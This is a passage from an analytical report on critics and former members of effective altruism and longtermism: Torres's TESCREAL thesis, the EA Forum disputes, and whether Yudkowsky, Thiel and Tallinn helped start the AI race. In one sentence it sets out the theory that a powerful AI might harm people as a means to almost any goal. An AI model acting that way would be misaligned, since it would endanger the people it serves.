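Critics have a better case against Torres's use of sources, because Torres cuts two quotations in ways that make Bostrom sound more callous than he was. Torres quotes a line in which Bostrom ranks reducing existential risk first, second, third and fourth among our priorities. The *Response* points out that the sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", a group Bostrom does not belong to. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad".

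The most bitter dispute is over a passage in the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist, which the Current Affairs essay quotes in full. Beckstead reasons that people in rich countries innovate more, so saving one of them has larger ripple effects. It therefore seemed to him that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Torres argues that this reasoning supports white supremacy, using the term in a scholarly sense that covers systems that preserve white advantage regardless of anyone's intent.

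Julia Wise replied that the passage depends heavily on the qualifier "other things being equal". Saving a life costs far less in poor countries, and Beckstead was giving a tenth of his graduate stipend to poverty charities around the time he wrote it. The CSER co-director added that the same reasoning applied to the twelfth century would favour saving people in what is now Turkey over people in war-ravaged Britain. Even so, jtm found the passage "very objectionable", and another reader thought the scholarly term could fairly apply to the claim, though not to Beckstead. Torres had found a weak spot, but made it much harder to discuss by using a phrase that most readers understand as an accusation of racial hatred.

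When critics have questioned Torres's accuracy, Torres has accused them of inaccuracy in turn. Writing as philosophytorres, they told one critic that virtually every point "misrepresents what I wrote", and another that a supposedly charitable summary of the argument was "abysmal". They also said that the short book was aimed at "Bostromism", a combination of transhumanism and total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing). Belfield agrees with many of the criticisms of Bostrom but thinks they don't apply to Ord's newer version. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection" in which humanity would decide what future it wants before it changes itself or settles space. On Belfield's reading, much of the disagreement with Torres is about whether Bostrom's early papers still represent the movement.

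*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, makes a case against longtermism that does not depend on how Torres quotes Bostrom. It argues that longtermism draws attention away from present misery and leaves harmful economic structures unexamined. To the first point, longtermists reply that they are deciding where the next dollar will do the most good. According to the *Response*, philanthropists were spending $5 to $9 billion a year on climate change, while longtermist causes received about $200 million.

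### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 Torres broadened their criticism to seven ideologies, for which they and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL (Data & Society, *Émile P. Torres*). The seven are transhumanism, Extropianism (a libertarian branch of transhumanism), Singularitarianism, cosmism (the wish to spread minds through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Mindplex). *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) introduced the word to a general audience.

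The thesis combines three claims. The first is historical. Torres told Population Balance that transhumanism arose in the early twentieth century as a replacement for Christianity, and that the biologist Julian Huxley first developed it in *Religion Without Revelation*. Huxley was also a leading eugenicist, and Torres and Gebru subtitled their 2024 paper *Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence*. Ord was writing papers with Bostrom in 2006, before EA existed, and Torres thinks those papers defended transhumanism. The second claim is that followers of all seven ideologies look forward to much the same future, in which enhanced or digital beings colonise space. The third is that this vision and the profit motive drive the race to build AGI, which people who set out to warn about AI helped to start.

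The historical claim has decent support. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a scholarly history of the field, Beard and Torres describe a first wave of research built on "an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview" and a second that grew out of longtermism. But a shared history can't show that the present ideas are wrong. The *Response* draws a comparison with medicine, which also has a record of atrocious experiments, and describes transhumanism as a fringe view among longtermists. Beard and Torres also treat the two waves as distinct, which is hard to reconcile with Torres's recent description of longtermism as "just" transhumanism plus space expansion on a utilitarian base.

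Most critics of the acronym TESCREAL object that it lumps opponents together. An effective altruist who buys bed nets may never have heard of Extropianism, and someone can fear AI without wanting to upload their mind to a computer. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who once called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, wants technology to advance as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky would ban all work on AGI. Torres replies that the two sides want the same future but disagree about how to reach it, since Yudkowsky, as Torres describes him, would redirect the money from AGI to engineering more intelligent humans.

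That answer is fair as far as it goes, but governments have to decide on the route. The TESCREAL label covers both the people racing to build superintelligence and the people trying to outlaw it, so it gives no guidance on whether to build it. It is more useful for describing who influenced whom in Silicon Valley. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology* applies the same method to the label's inventors and traces their talk of secular religion to theological debates of the early to mid-twentieth century, so if a doctrine's ancestry counted against it, both sides would be affected.

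### The charge that EA is a cult

Torres calls the whole of EA "a dangerous cult", and argues in Current Affairs that if members believe failure would be a cosmic catastrophe, they will see critics as a threat to everything they value and may use extraordinary means to stop them. Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists after Torres published a short critique. Another early member, Simon Jenkins, reported that his critical post vanished from an EA Facebook group within an hour and that an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism then phoned him about it. The 2026 newsletter also accuses EA's leaders of hypocrisy, comparing them to televangelists because they preached modesty while their umbrella body had bought an English country house for $18.5 million.

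In *Phil Torres’ article*, an EA Forum member replies that the stories of intimidation don't match their own experience. The *Response* says that longtermists invite critics to speak at prominent events and often criticise longtermism themselves. jtm's syllabus, which included Torres's own book, supports this. Jenkins's story, if accurate, shows somebody protecting the movement's reputation in a heavy-handed way. Buying a country house may be hypocritical, but it gives nobody control over members' lives. Many members have nobody in EA they feel able to turn to, and a cult could hardly function that way. The word "cult" comes closer to describing the small core whose jobs, homes and friends are all inside the movement.

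Torres's conduct became part of the dispute. In the discussion of Belfield's post, a member named Halstead said that Torres had called him a white supremacist for much of two years because he had once criticised Torres, and had kept messaging him on Facebook. Torres called the claim about the messages "very misleading" and asked for permission to publish screenshots. The co-director said that Torres had been a visitor at CSER but had claimed in the media to work there, and Torres accused him of lying. The EA Forum's moderators reviewed material from both and found the co-director's claims "open to interpretation but clearly not deliberate lies". Torres had still listed the centre as an employer on Facebook and LinkedIn after leaving, which the moderators considered an easy mistake.

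On 12 May 2021 the forum's moderators banned Torres for a year for rudeness and unfounded accusations. They said the ban was unrelated to Torres's academic work, which others could still post and defend. They also warned Halstead for making accusations he had not yet backed up, though he later gave them evidence they found satisfactory.

The co-director said he had told colleagues still working with Torres about his concerns and left the choice to them. It is unclear whether this was the pressure Torres described. At least one collaboration survived, since Torres and Beard's history of the field came out in 2024.

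### A change of view, with little stated regret

Torres openly described themselves in Aeon as "a former longtermist" who had published a whole book defending the idea. They call longtermism perhaps the most dangerous secular belief system in the world, which implies that the book promoted something dangerous, but they do not say so explicitly. They say they "now reject" the belief that superintelligence was inevitable, but nothing more about it. They told Population Balance that, while contributing to the literature, they were well aware of the irony of blaming technology for our danger and prescribing more technology as the cure. Torres does not say in any of these statements that they wish they had not written the work or that they believe it did harm.

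More often, Torres cites their past as a qualification. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, an appeal to journalists, Torres (2026) mentions being an active member of the community from 2009 to 2019 and a survey that ranked them sixth among the most prolific authors on existential risk. Torres says this is only to show "direct and extensive knowledge of this community". The CSER co-director complained that Torres had never examined their own writings as severely as Beckstead's. By this report's test, Torres has publicly rejected ideas they once promoted, and any regret is implied.

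### The critic's work in 2026

Torres now spends much of their working life opposing the movement. They completed a doctorate in 2023 with a dissertation on the history of ideas about human extinction, held a postdoctoral position at Case Western Reserve University until 2025, and now write a newsletter. In it, Torres wrote on 18 September 2026 that they needed 97 more paid subscribers to cover the year's bills. Five days later, in *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) put the number at 92.

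In October, Torres (2026), in *Humor and Dread*, announced that they were talking with about fifteen academics and activists about founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute". The group had a little starting money and wanted to expand quickly. Torres hoped the institute might publish their finished book on the TESCREAL movement, which Bloomsbury could not bring out until spring 2028. On 9 November the institute still had no name or website. Torres was looking for funders and thought that the young progressives entering Congress after the midterm elections might listen. On 3 December, Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, applied the old argument about numbers to AI models. They warned that utilitarians at AI companies might persuade policymakers to grant the models moral standing, which would provide an excuse to put human needs second.

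Torres lives partly on newsletter subscriptions, which gives them a reason to keep their accusations strong and little reason to say that the movement has improved. Staff at EA organisations have the opposite incentive, and their salaries are usually more secure. Money is a poor explanation for Torres's original change of mind, because the newsletter came years later and, by Torres's account, they lost three collaborations over the early critique. But money may help explain why Torres, who hoped in early 2021 to rehabilitate longtermism, is now raising funds for an institute to oppose it.

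## Peter Thiel, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the start of the AI race

Torres and others think that people who set out to warn about AI helped start the race to build it. If they are right, the movement hastened what it most feared, which would be a stronger reason for regret than any flaw in longtermist philosophy. Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel, an investor who funded the Singularity Institute in its early years, are both unhappy with this history, but for opposite reasons. Thiel complains that the institute turned against technology, while Yudkowsky thinks every leading AI company should shut down, including two that his work helped start.

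### From the Singularity Summit to OpenAI

Yudkowsky at first wanted to build AGI himself. He left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, taught himself computer science and joined the Extropians online, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met Yudkowsky when Yudkowsky was a teenager, recalled that he seemed to think AGI was coming soon and that nobody else was smart enough to create it. When Yudkowsky set up the SL4 mailing list in 2001, its stated subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity".

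Yudkowsky first changed his mind about whether a very intelligent machine would be kind. In *Can We Survive AI?*, the podcaster Sam Harris (2025) interviewed him and Nate Soares about their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky said he had made "metaphysical errors" when he was young. He had thought that something very smart would automatically be nice, because people had become a bit smarter, more powerful and nicer over the course of history. He dated "the first tiny fringe of concern" to 2001.

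Bostrom had raised the objection earlier, on the Extropians' mailing list in December 1998. Yudkowsky argued there that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without wanting to act morally. Yudkowsky came to accept this idea, now known as orthogonality. He added that harming people might help a machine achieve almost any goal ("instrumental convergence"), and that AI might suddenly become far more capable (an "intelligence explosion"). Together these ideas suggest that people would have to get a machine's goals right before it became powerful. In 2005 Yudkowsky moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on "friendly AI", which would care about human wellbeing.

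Yudkowsky publicly admitted that he was wrong, but his case differs from the others in this survey because he became the movement's best-known voice as a result of giving up the belief that had made him hurry to build AI.

In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and danger of AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, around the time they founded DeepMind, a London company whose stated goal was to build AGI. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel that year, according to DT Next. Torres writes in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion after the summit and asked for money, and that Thiel offered $1.85 million. The accounts differ on how much credit goes to Yudkowsky personally and how much to his conference, but they agree that DeepMind met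 its first major investor through his circle. Google bought the company in 2014.

OpenAI followed in 2015. On 3 February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, and had helped DeepMind raise money when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window", meaning that respectable people did not discuss it. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start openai" and suggested that he might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

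Altman knows what influenced him, but he also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, who had been blaming companies like OpenAI for humanity's coming death. Thanking him for his help would sting. The reporter in *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) thought that, read a certain way, Altman was trolling. Torres thinks he was partly trolling and also right. Altman's claim about DeepMind fits what other people have said about its funding. His claim about OpenAI depends more on his own word, and "more than anyone else" is his opinion.

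### Thiel's complaint about the "Luddite" institute

Thiel talked about the institute in an Oxford Union speech, which a blogger partly transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). The phrase "second thoughts" comes from the blogger, who called this framing "speculative and somewhat polemical".

According to Thiel, people in about 2003 were still hopeful about AI, even those with misgivings about biotechnology or nuclear power. They thought a machine as smart as a person would be somewhat dangerous and would take hard work to make friendly. Thiel remembered the Singularity Institute as wanting faster progress with a little care. By 2015, when he had got back in touch with people there, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and he thought the institute had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He sensed a shift from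 transhumanism to something "Luddite", with people believing AI was bad on balance and wanting to slow it down.

Thiel said an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky finally confirmed his suspicion. In it, Yudkowsky announces a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". Thiel read out the opening, where Yudkowsky writes that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want. Thiel joked that people who won't even try very hard don't deserve to die with much dignity.

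Thiel gave the month of the post but not the day, which was 1 April. The post was mostly serious, though some readers took it for an April Fools' joke because of the date. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a sympathetic critic points out that Yudkowsky had talked about dying with dignity many times in late 2021, and guesses that only the official-sounding announcement was a joke.

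Thiel was therefore right that Yudkowsky expected humanity to lose, but wrong if he took the post as an announcement that MIRI was giving up. Yudkowsky was suggesting that people keep doing whatever slightly raises the odds of survival, without telling themselves that the odds are good. The critic shared this aim but disliked the wording, and preferred to think like a player of the card game Magic who will probably lose but keeps looking for the unlikely draw that would still win.

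Thiel also gets the chronology wrong. By Yudkowsky's account, he began worrying in 2001, before the hopeful period that Thiel remembers, and friendly AI was his main project by 2005. He later came to think it less likely that anybody would succeed. Someone who wants safe superintelligence but concludes that nobody knows how to make it will want to slow down, even if his hopes for the future haven't changed. "Luddite" is a poor description of Yudkowsky in other respects too. He told The New York Times that AI could be useful for tutoring and drug discovery, and he hopes that technology will one day make people much more intelligent.

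In the Oxford passage, Thiel criticizes what the institute became but does not say he wishes he had kept his money, so this report does not count the passage as regret. He also had less to regret than the story suggests, because he wanted AI to move faster and, through the institute, met the founders of a company that sped it up.

### Yudkowsky's second change of mind

Until about 2022, Yudkowsky's main answer to the danger of AI was research, his own and others', on making powerful AI safe. He then stopped expecting that research to succeed in time and, as TIME describes, decided to tell people not to build such AI at all. He began in February 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. He had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, so he kept speaking publicly.

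Harlan (2024) announced in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI, too, had made broad public communication and policy change its top priority, although it still supported some technical research. He explained that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time.

Yudkowsky's critics see a pattern in these changes. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an EA Forum contributor who had read his old papers and mailing-list discussions had the impression that "some dramatic and confident belief about technological trajectories and risks" had guided each stage of his career. That is a reason to be careful about his present certainty. But both of his changes of mind moved him further from wanting to build AI, and he has never retracted the fear that prompted the first.

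Some LessWrong readers believe Yudkowsky has admitted that his own work made matters worse. According to one, he said that he had mainly gotten a lot of people interested in AI, helped OpenAI and DeepMind come into existence, and so made the situation dramatically worse by his own standards. Another vaguely remembered something similar but could recall only a tweet blaming Elon Musk.

Yudkowsky's documented remarks about OpenAI express grief. On a podcast in early 2023 he recalled crying alone late at night after its creation and thinking, "We will not rise above." According to Big Think, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that he realized on the day OpenAI launched that "humanity probably wasn't going to survive this". In these remarks he blames the people who chose to build AI and does not mention having inspired them. A half-remembered admission is too weak a basis for saying that he regrets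 the effects of his work, though he may well feel some responsibility.

### Jaan Tallinn and the failure of "Plan A"

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, has been more open about his own part. Around 2008 he came across Yudkowsky's essays, about a thousand of them, and wrote software to put them in order and annotate the links. He eventually emailed Yudkowsky, and in March 2009 the two talked for four hours in an airport restaurant. Tallinn came away persuaded.

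He then put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said. An AI company that would find investors anyway might behave better if some of those investors worried about extinction, and any profits could pay for safety work. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, and he sat on its board.

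In 2021 Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. The company's closeness to the movement later drove some members away. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, worth $124 million. He told Semafor that he had thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed everybody up. He did not take a board seat, and argued for giving one to a safety researcher he trusted.

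In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. Anthropic and the other companies he had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company never signs petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading companies, but he no longer believed in his strategy. "Plan A failed," he said. He wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be working on something so dangerous.

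Three years later he was no more confident. In an interview for the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast in late April 2026, he said that much of the movement's technical safety research had helped make AI more capable. "Sign uncertainties are everywhere," he said, meaning that people can be fairly sure their work has an effect but much less sure that the effect is good. He also doubted that investors have much control, saying he can't make a company do something it doesn't want to do. He said he had turned down the Anthropic board seat because it would have been a conflict of interest with his nonprofit work.

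Tallinn comes closer than Thiel or Yudkowsky to regretting the effects of what he did. He describes a strategy he pursued, explains why he chose it and says that it failed. But he has also told critics that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he had not, and that a world in which he declined to invest doesn't look obviously better to him. On this account, his money did less good than he hoped, but he doesn't say that it did harm. He has a financial interest in that conclusion because he still holds a stake in Anthropic, though he also uses his investment profits to fund safety work.

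### The case that the warnings sped up AI

Three writers have argued at length that the movement accelerated what it feared. Their claims differ and support one another less than they may seem to.

The broadest account is by Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He has moved in and around rationalist circles for years and calls the movement's record "abysmal". He argues that anyone who convinces ambitious people that superintelligence is possible and immensely powerful gives them a reason to build it, whatever warnings come attached. The main events in his account are:

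- 2010–2011: DeepMind gets early money from Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute, and from Tallinn.
- 2015: Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever attend a Future of Life Institute conference and sign a letter on AI safety. Months later they help to found OpenAI.
- 2015–2022: EA's main conferences invite leaders of AI companies to speak and recruit.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy directs $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky gets a seat on its board.
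- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic, citing rationalist ideas about alignment.

Landau-Taylor adds that the danger was obvious at the time. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected their campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed up AI research. Both knew the argument and agreed that this was entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk. His is the only account of these conversations. If he remembers them correctly, the leaders knowingly took a risk, which bears on how much blame they deserve but does not show that the campaign did more harm than good.

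He also writes that leading "AI Doomers" have since said they regret their role in launching the companies, but he names none of them. Tallinn is the obvious candidate, but his own statements do not go as far as expressing regret.

Torres goes further in Salon, suggesting that without the doomers "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". Their evidence is largely the connections between the people involved. Legg posted on Yudkowsky's mailing list and later on LessWrong, where in 2011 he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century", a year after co-founding a company to build it. Yudkowsky's writing persuaded Tallinn, who helped fund Anthropic. Torres thinks many doomers reasoned that since somebody would build AGI, it had better be them, and compares the movement's leaders to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain.

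These links show that the movement took part in starting the AI race, but Torres needs to show that the race would not have started without it.

The third writer, henryaj, concentrates on what members did once they were inside the companies, having joined EA in about 2013 and pledged in 2016 to give to effective charities. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, written in August 2026, responds to the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews, who had recently lamented not taking the AI warnings seriously in 2015. In response, henryaj thinks that being right sometimes does more damage than being wrong. Virologists, for example, were right that viruses are dangerous, but experiments that made viruses more dangerous may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

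henryaj gives two technical examples. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a safety technique. A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous collection of writing, so it may answer a question with more questions. In RLHF, people compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This made models more obedient and also turned them into products that millions of people wanted to use.

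A small group of effective altruists also worked out early that language models improve predictably as they get bigger. These "scaling laws" let a company estimate how well a model would perform before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. henryaj quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of what happened next at OpenAI. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand specialised chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one new language model. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to go more gradually.

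That episode is better evidence than any list of acquaintances, because OpenAI would probably have built its large model later if Amodei had lost the argument. But it is evidence about a member's engineering decisions, not about the public warnings. The warnings might have had no such effect if members had stayed out of the companies. henryaj also concedes that "the counterfactual is unknown" and that all this might have happened anyway.

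Even if the movement sped up AI development, it may not have made the world less safe. As a hypothetical example, suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving superintelligence if careless people build it and a 30% chance if worried people do, and each additional year of safety research beforehand adds two percentage points. If the warnings put worried people in charge but left three fewer years for research, they would have raised the chance of survival by four points, but with six fewer years they would have lowered it by two.

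Landau-Taylor does not accept that extra years before AGI would help. He thinks American institutions are in decline, so a delay could easily leave the decision to a less competent government, and if AGI were coming soon he would want it sooner. On that view, speeding up AI did no obvious harm, and his complaint is that the movement failed by its own standards. However, many people who want a delay want it for alignment research, which can build on earlier results even while governments get worse, so for them losing those years is a real harm.

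### Would others have built it anyway?

The usual defence is that AI was coming regardless. How good a defence it is depends on the year.

The argument that the labs would have found backers anyway is strongest for Anthropic, because by 2021 investors were eager to fund well-known AI researchers. Tallinn is probably right that its founders could have raised the money elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for DeepMind, because in 2010 hardly anyone with money took AGI seriously, as Altman's remark about the Overton window implies. Yudkowsky's conference was one of the few places where a founder could meet someone who did.

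DeepMind matters here because later AI companies formed partly in reaction to earlier ones. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that Hassabis and Legg had met at a lecture on safety. When Musk and Altman discussed founding OpenAI, they talked about being safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. Mallaby called this "a competitive safety thing". If DeepMind had failed to find an investor, its rivals would have had one less reason to form, but they could still have followed without Yudkowsky's introduction if another investor had stepped in.

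henryaj doubts that anyone else was about to spend millions of dollars on training large language models, or even wanted to. A Chinese lab has since released a model that henryaj describes as nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and far cheaper. This shows how quickly others can follow once somebody has proved that a method works, but not when they would have tried it on their own.

Defenders also argue that without the movement, a trading firm or an ordinary technology giant might have developed AGI under leaders who had never thought about extinction. Anthropic gives this argument some support. Tallinn told Semafor that the company could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. In 2026 it held back a more powerful model, Mythos, which Tallinn described to Hsu as the first serious counterexample to his view that companies won't restrain themselves.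 He was also encouraged that Amodei and Hassabis had called in January for some kind of slowdown.

However, having several careful companies can be worse than having one. According to Tallinn, Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead, then use it to stop and work on safety. The plan failed when OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI appeared, because any company that stopped would drop out of the race. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude did not prevent the public race either, since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Founders' worries have not brought spending on safety close to spending on AI development. Tallinn estimated that the world now spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and training, and less than $1 billion on safety research.

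Tallinn believes that many leaders of AI companies are sincere about the danger, but he pointed out that acknowledging it also helps them hire. Talented researchers understand that AI could get out of control and are reluctant to work for someone who dismisses the idea. He thought this might be one reason Mark Zuckerberg ended up paying billions for staff at Meta. If so, the warnings gave worried founders an advantage in recruiting, which may have made the leading companies both more careful and faster.

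Yudkowsky accepts part of the defenders' premise but rejects their conclusion. He told The New York Times that some of Anthropic's employees were "noticeably better than the pack" and OpenAI's management noticeably worse, but that none of this made a difference. He thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so he expects even a careful builder to fail.

henryaj's essay offers another choice the movement might have made. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. He kept the finding to himself at first and urged colleagues not to spread the ideas, and he pressed the American government to build the weapon only when he believed that Germany was doing so. henryaj thinks the movement should perhaps have begun with secrecy as well. But secrecy would have had a cost, because it is hard to recruit safety researchers or ask for laws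 without telling people what the danger is. By 2010 it was probably also too late, since Kurzweil had been promising superintelligence to a mass audience for years.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful records would be DeepMind's from 2010 and 2011. If Hassabis had other serious offers when he went to Thiel, Yudkowsky's introduction did little more than save him time. The case that it accelerated AI would be much stronger if many investors had turned him down. Messages between OpenAI's founders from 2015 would be better evidence than a teasing tweet from 2023, because the founders wrote them before anyone was arguing over credit or blame.

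A historian could test henryaj's claim about language models with budgets and internal proposals from companies with few ties to the movement. If engineers there were asking for comparable training runs before OpenAI showed its results, other companies were close behind, and the movement sped up language models by perhaps a year or two. If the requests all came afterwards, it could have sped them up by much more. Until somebody finds such records, the evidence best supports the moderate claim that the movement probably brought the first AGI companies forward by an unknown amount. There is little reason to think that no race would ever have begun without it.

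It is easier to study whether worried founders behave better, because they are still running AI companies. Researchers could compare companies when each reached the same level of capability, looking at how long it held a model back, what share of its budget it spent on safety and how much it told the public when something went wrong. Meta and the Chinese labs would make useful comparisons, since the movement had less influence over them. But they have mostly been behind, and a company trying to catch up has its own reasons to release models quickly. Even companies with few ties to the movement have hired people who read the same warnings, so no comparison group is entirely free of its influence.

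## Zoe Cremer, FTX and the members who left

Many ordinary members of the movement joined as students and took career advice from people who funded AI companies or ran institutes. Some came to think that a few donors and leaders had too much power. Carla Zoe Cremer, a German researcher, made that complaint in detail before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. After the collapse, many ordinary members publicly expressed their own doubts.

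### From a trading test to Oxford

Cremer grew up in a left-wing family on a farm near Marburg and sold fair-trade coffee for charity. Kinstler (2022) reports in *The good delusion*, an article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that a friend at Oxford told her about EA. She pledged a tenth of her income for life. In June 2017, when she was 22, the magazine Stern profiled her in an article about why a banker can save more lives than a doctor, and she became a public face of the movement in Germany.

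The following year a senior member suggested that Cremer move across the Atlantic and trade cryptocurrency for the movement's causes. EA calls taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money "earning to give". She was in the last year of a biology degree, and people told her that education could wait. In her January 2023 Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer describes flying to Oxford to meet Sam Bankman-Fried, who was hiring for his new trading firm, Alameda Research. The candidates were all effective altruists picked by a central figure in the movement. During a day of practice trading, Bankman-Fried's team gave ill-prepared demonstrations, took twenty-minute naps and slipped into another room to discuss the candidates. She can't remember any of them asking who she was, and halfway through the day she gave up on the job.

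She went back to her studies and later became a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, where she worked on AI and existential risk. In July 2020 she posted an essay on the EA Forum about the movement's preference for "value-aligned" recruits, people who already share its outlook. She argued that hiring them saves time, because colleagues who agree have less to debate, but keeps out the people most likely to notice a mistake. She thought admiration for a few very clever men made this worse, because junior members who couldn't follow a leader's reasoning might doubt their own intelligence and say nothing. The essay became one of the forum's most-read posts that year, but Kinstler reports that nothing changed.

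Cremer had also seen a leaked draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019. It proposed scoring conference attendees by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. Candidates lost points for an average IQ and could gain them only above 120. Work on global poverty or climate change scored low, while work on AI or for EA organisations scored highest. The draft valued 13 points at 3 million "aligned dollars", or about $230,000 a point, and its test cases were real people Cremer knew. The man who had started the scheme told her that the centre had dropped it and agreed that members should know about it, but by her account nobody ever told them.

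When Milan Griffes (2023) linked to Cremer's essay on the EA Forum, reader Elliot Davies replied that the database it described was like the contact lists most charities keep. Greenpeace, for example, might record a teenager who signs a petition as a poor student who could give later, and phone them once a year to suggest joining. That is a fair point about the dollar signs, but as another reader said, such databases probably don't include guesses at people's IQ, and a charity's donors don't usually think of themselves as its community.

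### What "Democratising Risk" argues

In December 2021 Cremer published *Democratising Risk*, a long paper written with Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They accept that studying human extinction is vital, but object to the field's "techno-utopian approach", their term for its combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They think few people outside the field hold even one of these views.

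Cremer and Kemp's best example is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers anything that permanently stops humanity from reaching its technological potential. Under that definition, existential catastrophes include both a nuclear war that kills everybody and a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress. Most people would not put these two futures in the same category, so Cremer and Kemp think researchers should study what might kill us separately from what kind of future would be best.

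Their second complaint is that people in the field tend to list hazards, such as asteroids, engineered viruses and AI, and ask whether each could kill everyone. Researchers who study disasters also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do. For example, governments could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. This looks safe enough by itself, but if a nuclear war then stopped the spraying for years, all the warming it had been hiding would arrive at once. Someone who scores each hazard separately would miss this danger.

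Cremer and Kemp also say that the field neglects the option of not building dangerous technologies at all. They point to a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have worked. Their criticism applied more to the movement in 2021 than it does today, since by 2023 the Future of Life Institute was calling for a pause in AI development and Yudkowsky for a halt.

They report that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, and over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, Cremer's employer. They add that the Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk and later launched a $25 million AI safety programme with support from another billionaire, Vitalik Buterin. Large donors often also hold advisory positions, so the same few people can influence which questions researchers ask and which answers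 reach governments.

This matters more when the proposed solutions are drastic. Bostrom has discussed a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the police can stop anyone about to build a doomsday weapon. Cremer and Kemp reply that governments have often used emergencies to take powers they then kept. They would send such proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would have to live with the results. They also cite modelling in which a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a uniform group whose members are individually better.

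Readers found real gaps in the paper. A commenter called Rubi pointed out that it never deals with how a democracy could represent people who aren't born yet, though they are the people longtermists most want to protect. Rubi also objected that the paper calls the case for "differential technological development" (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones) unclear without setting out that case. Another reader responded to the remark that a future without industry need not be abhorrent by asking whether the authors had considered that nearly half of all children might die in it.

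Cremer and Kemp answered that they were listing open questions, not settling them, and that nobody expects the field's standard texts to rebut every objection. Rubi replied that pointing out bad assumptions is how one argues against something. Rubi is right about the style, because the paper often asserts claims it should argue for. But the point about definitions still holds. It is also hard to see why a billionaire's foundation should be able to speak for future people if an assembly can't.

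### Twenty-eight versions

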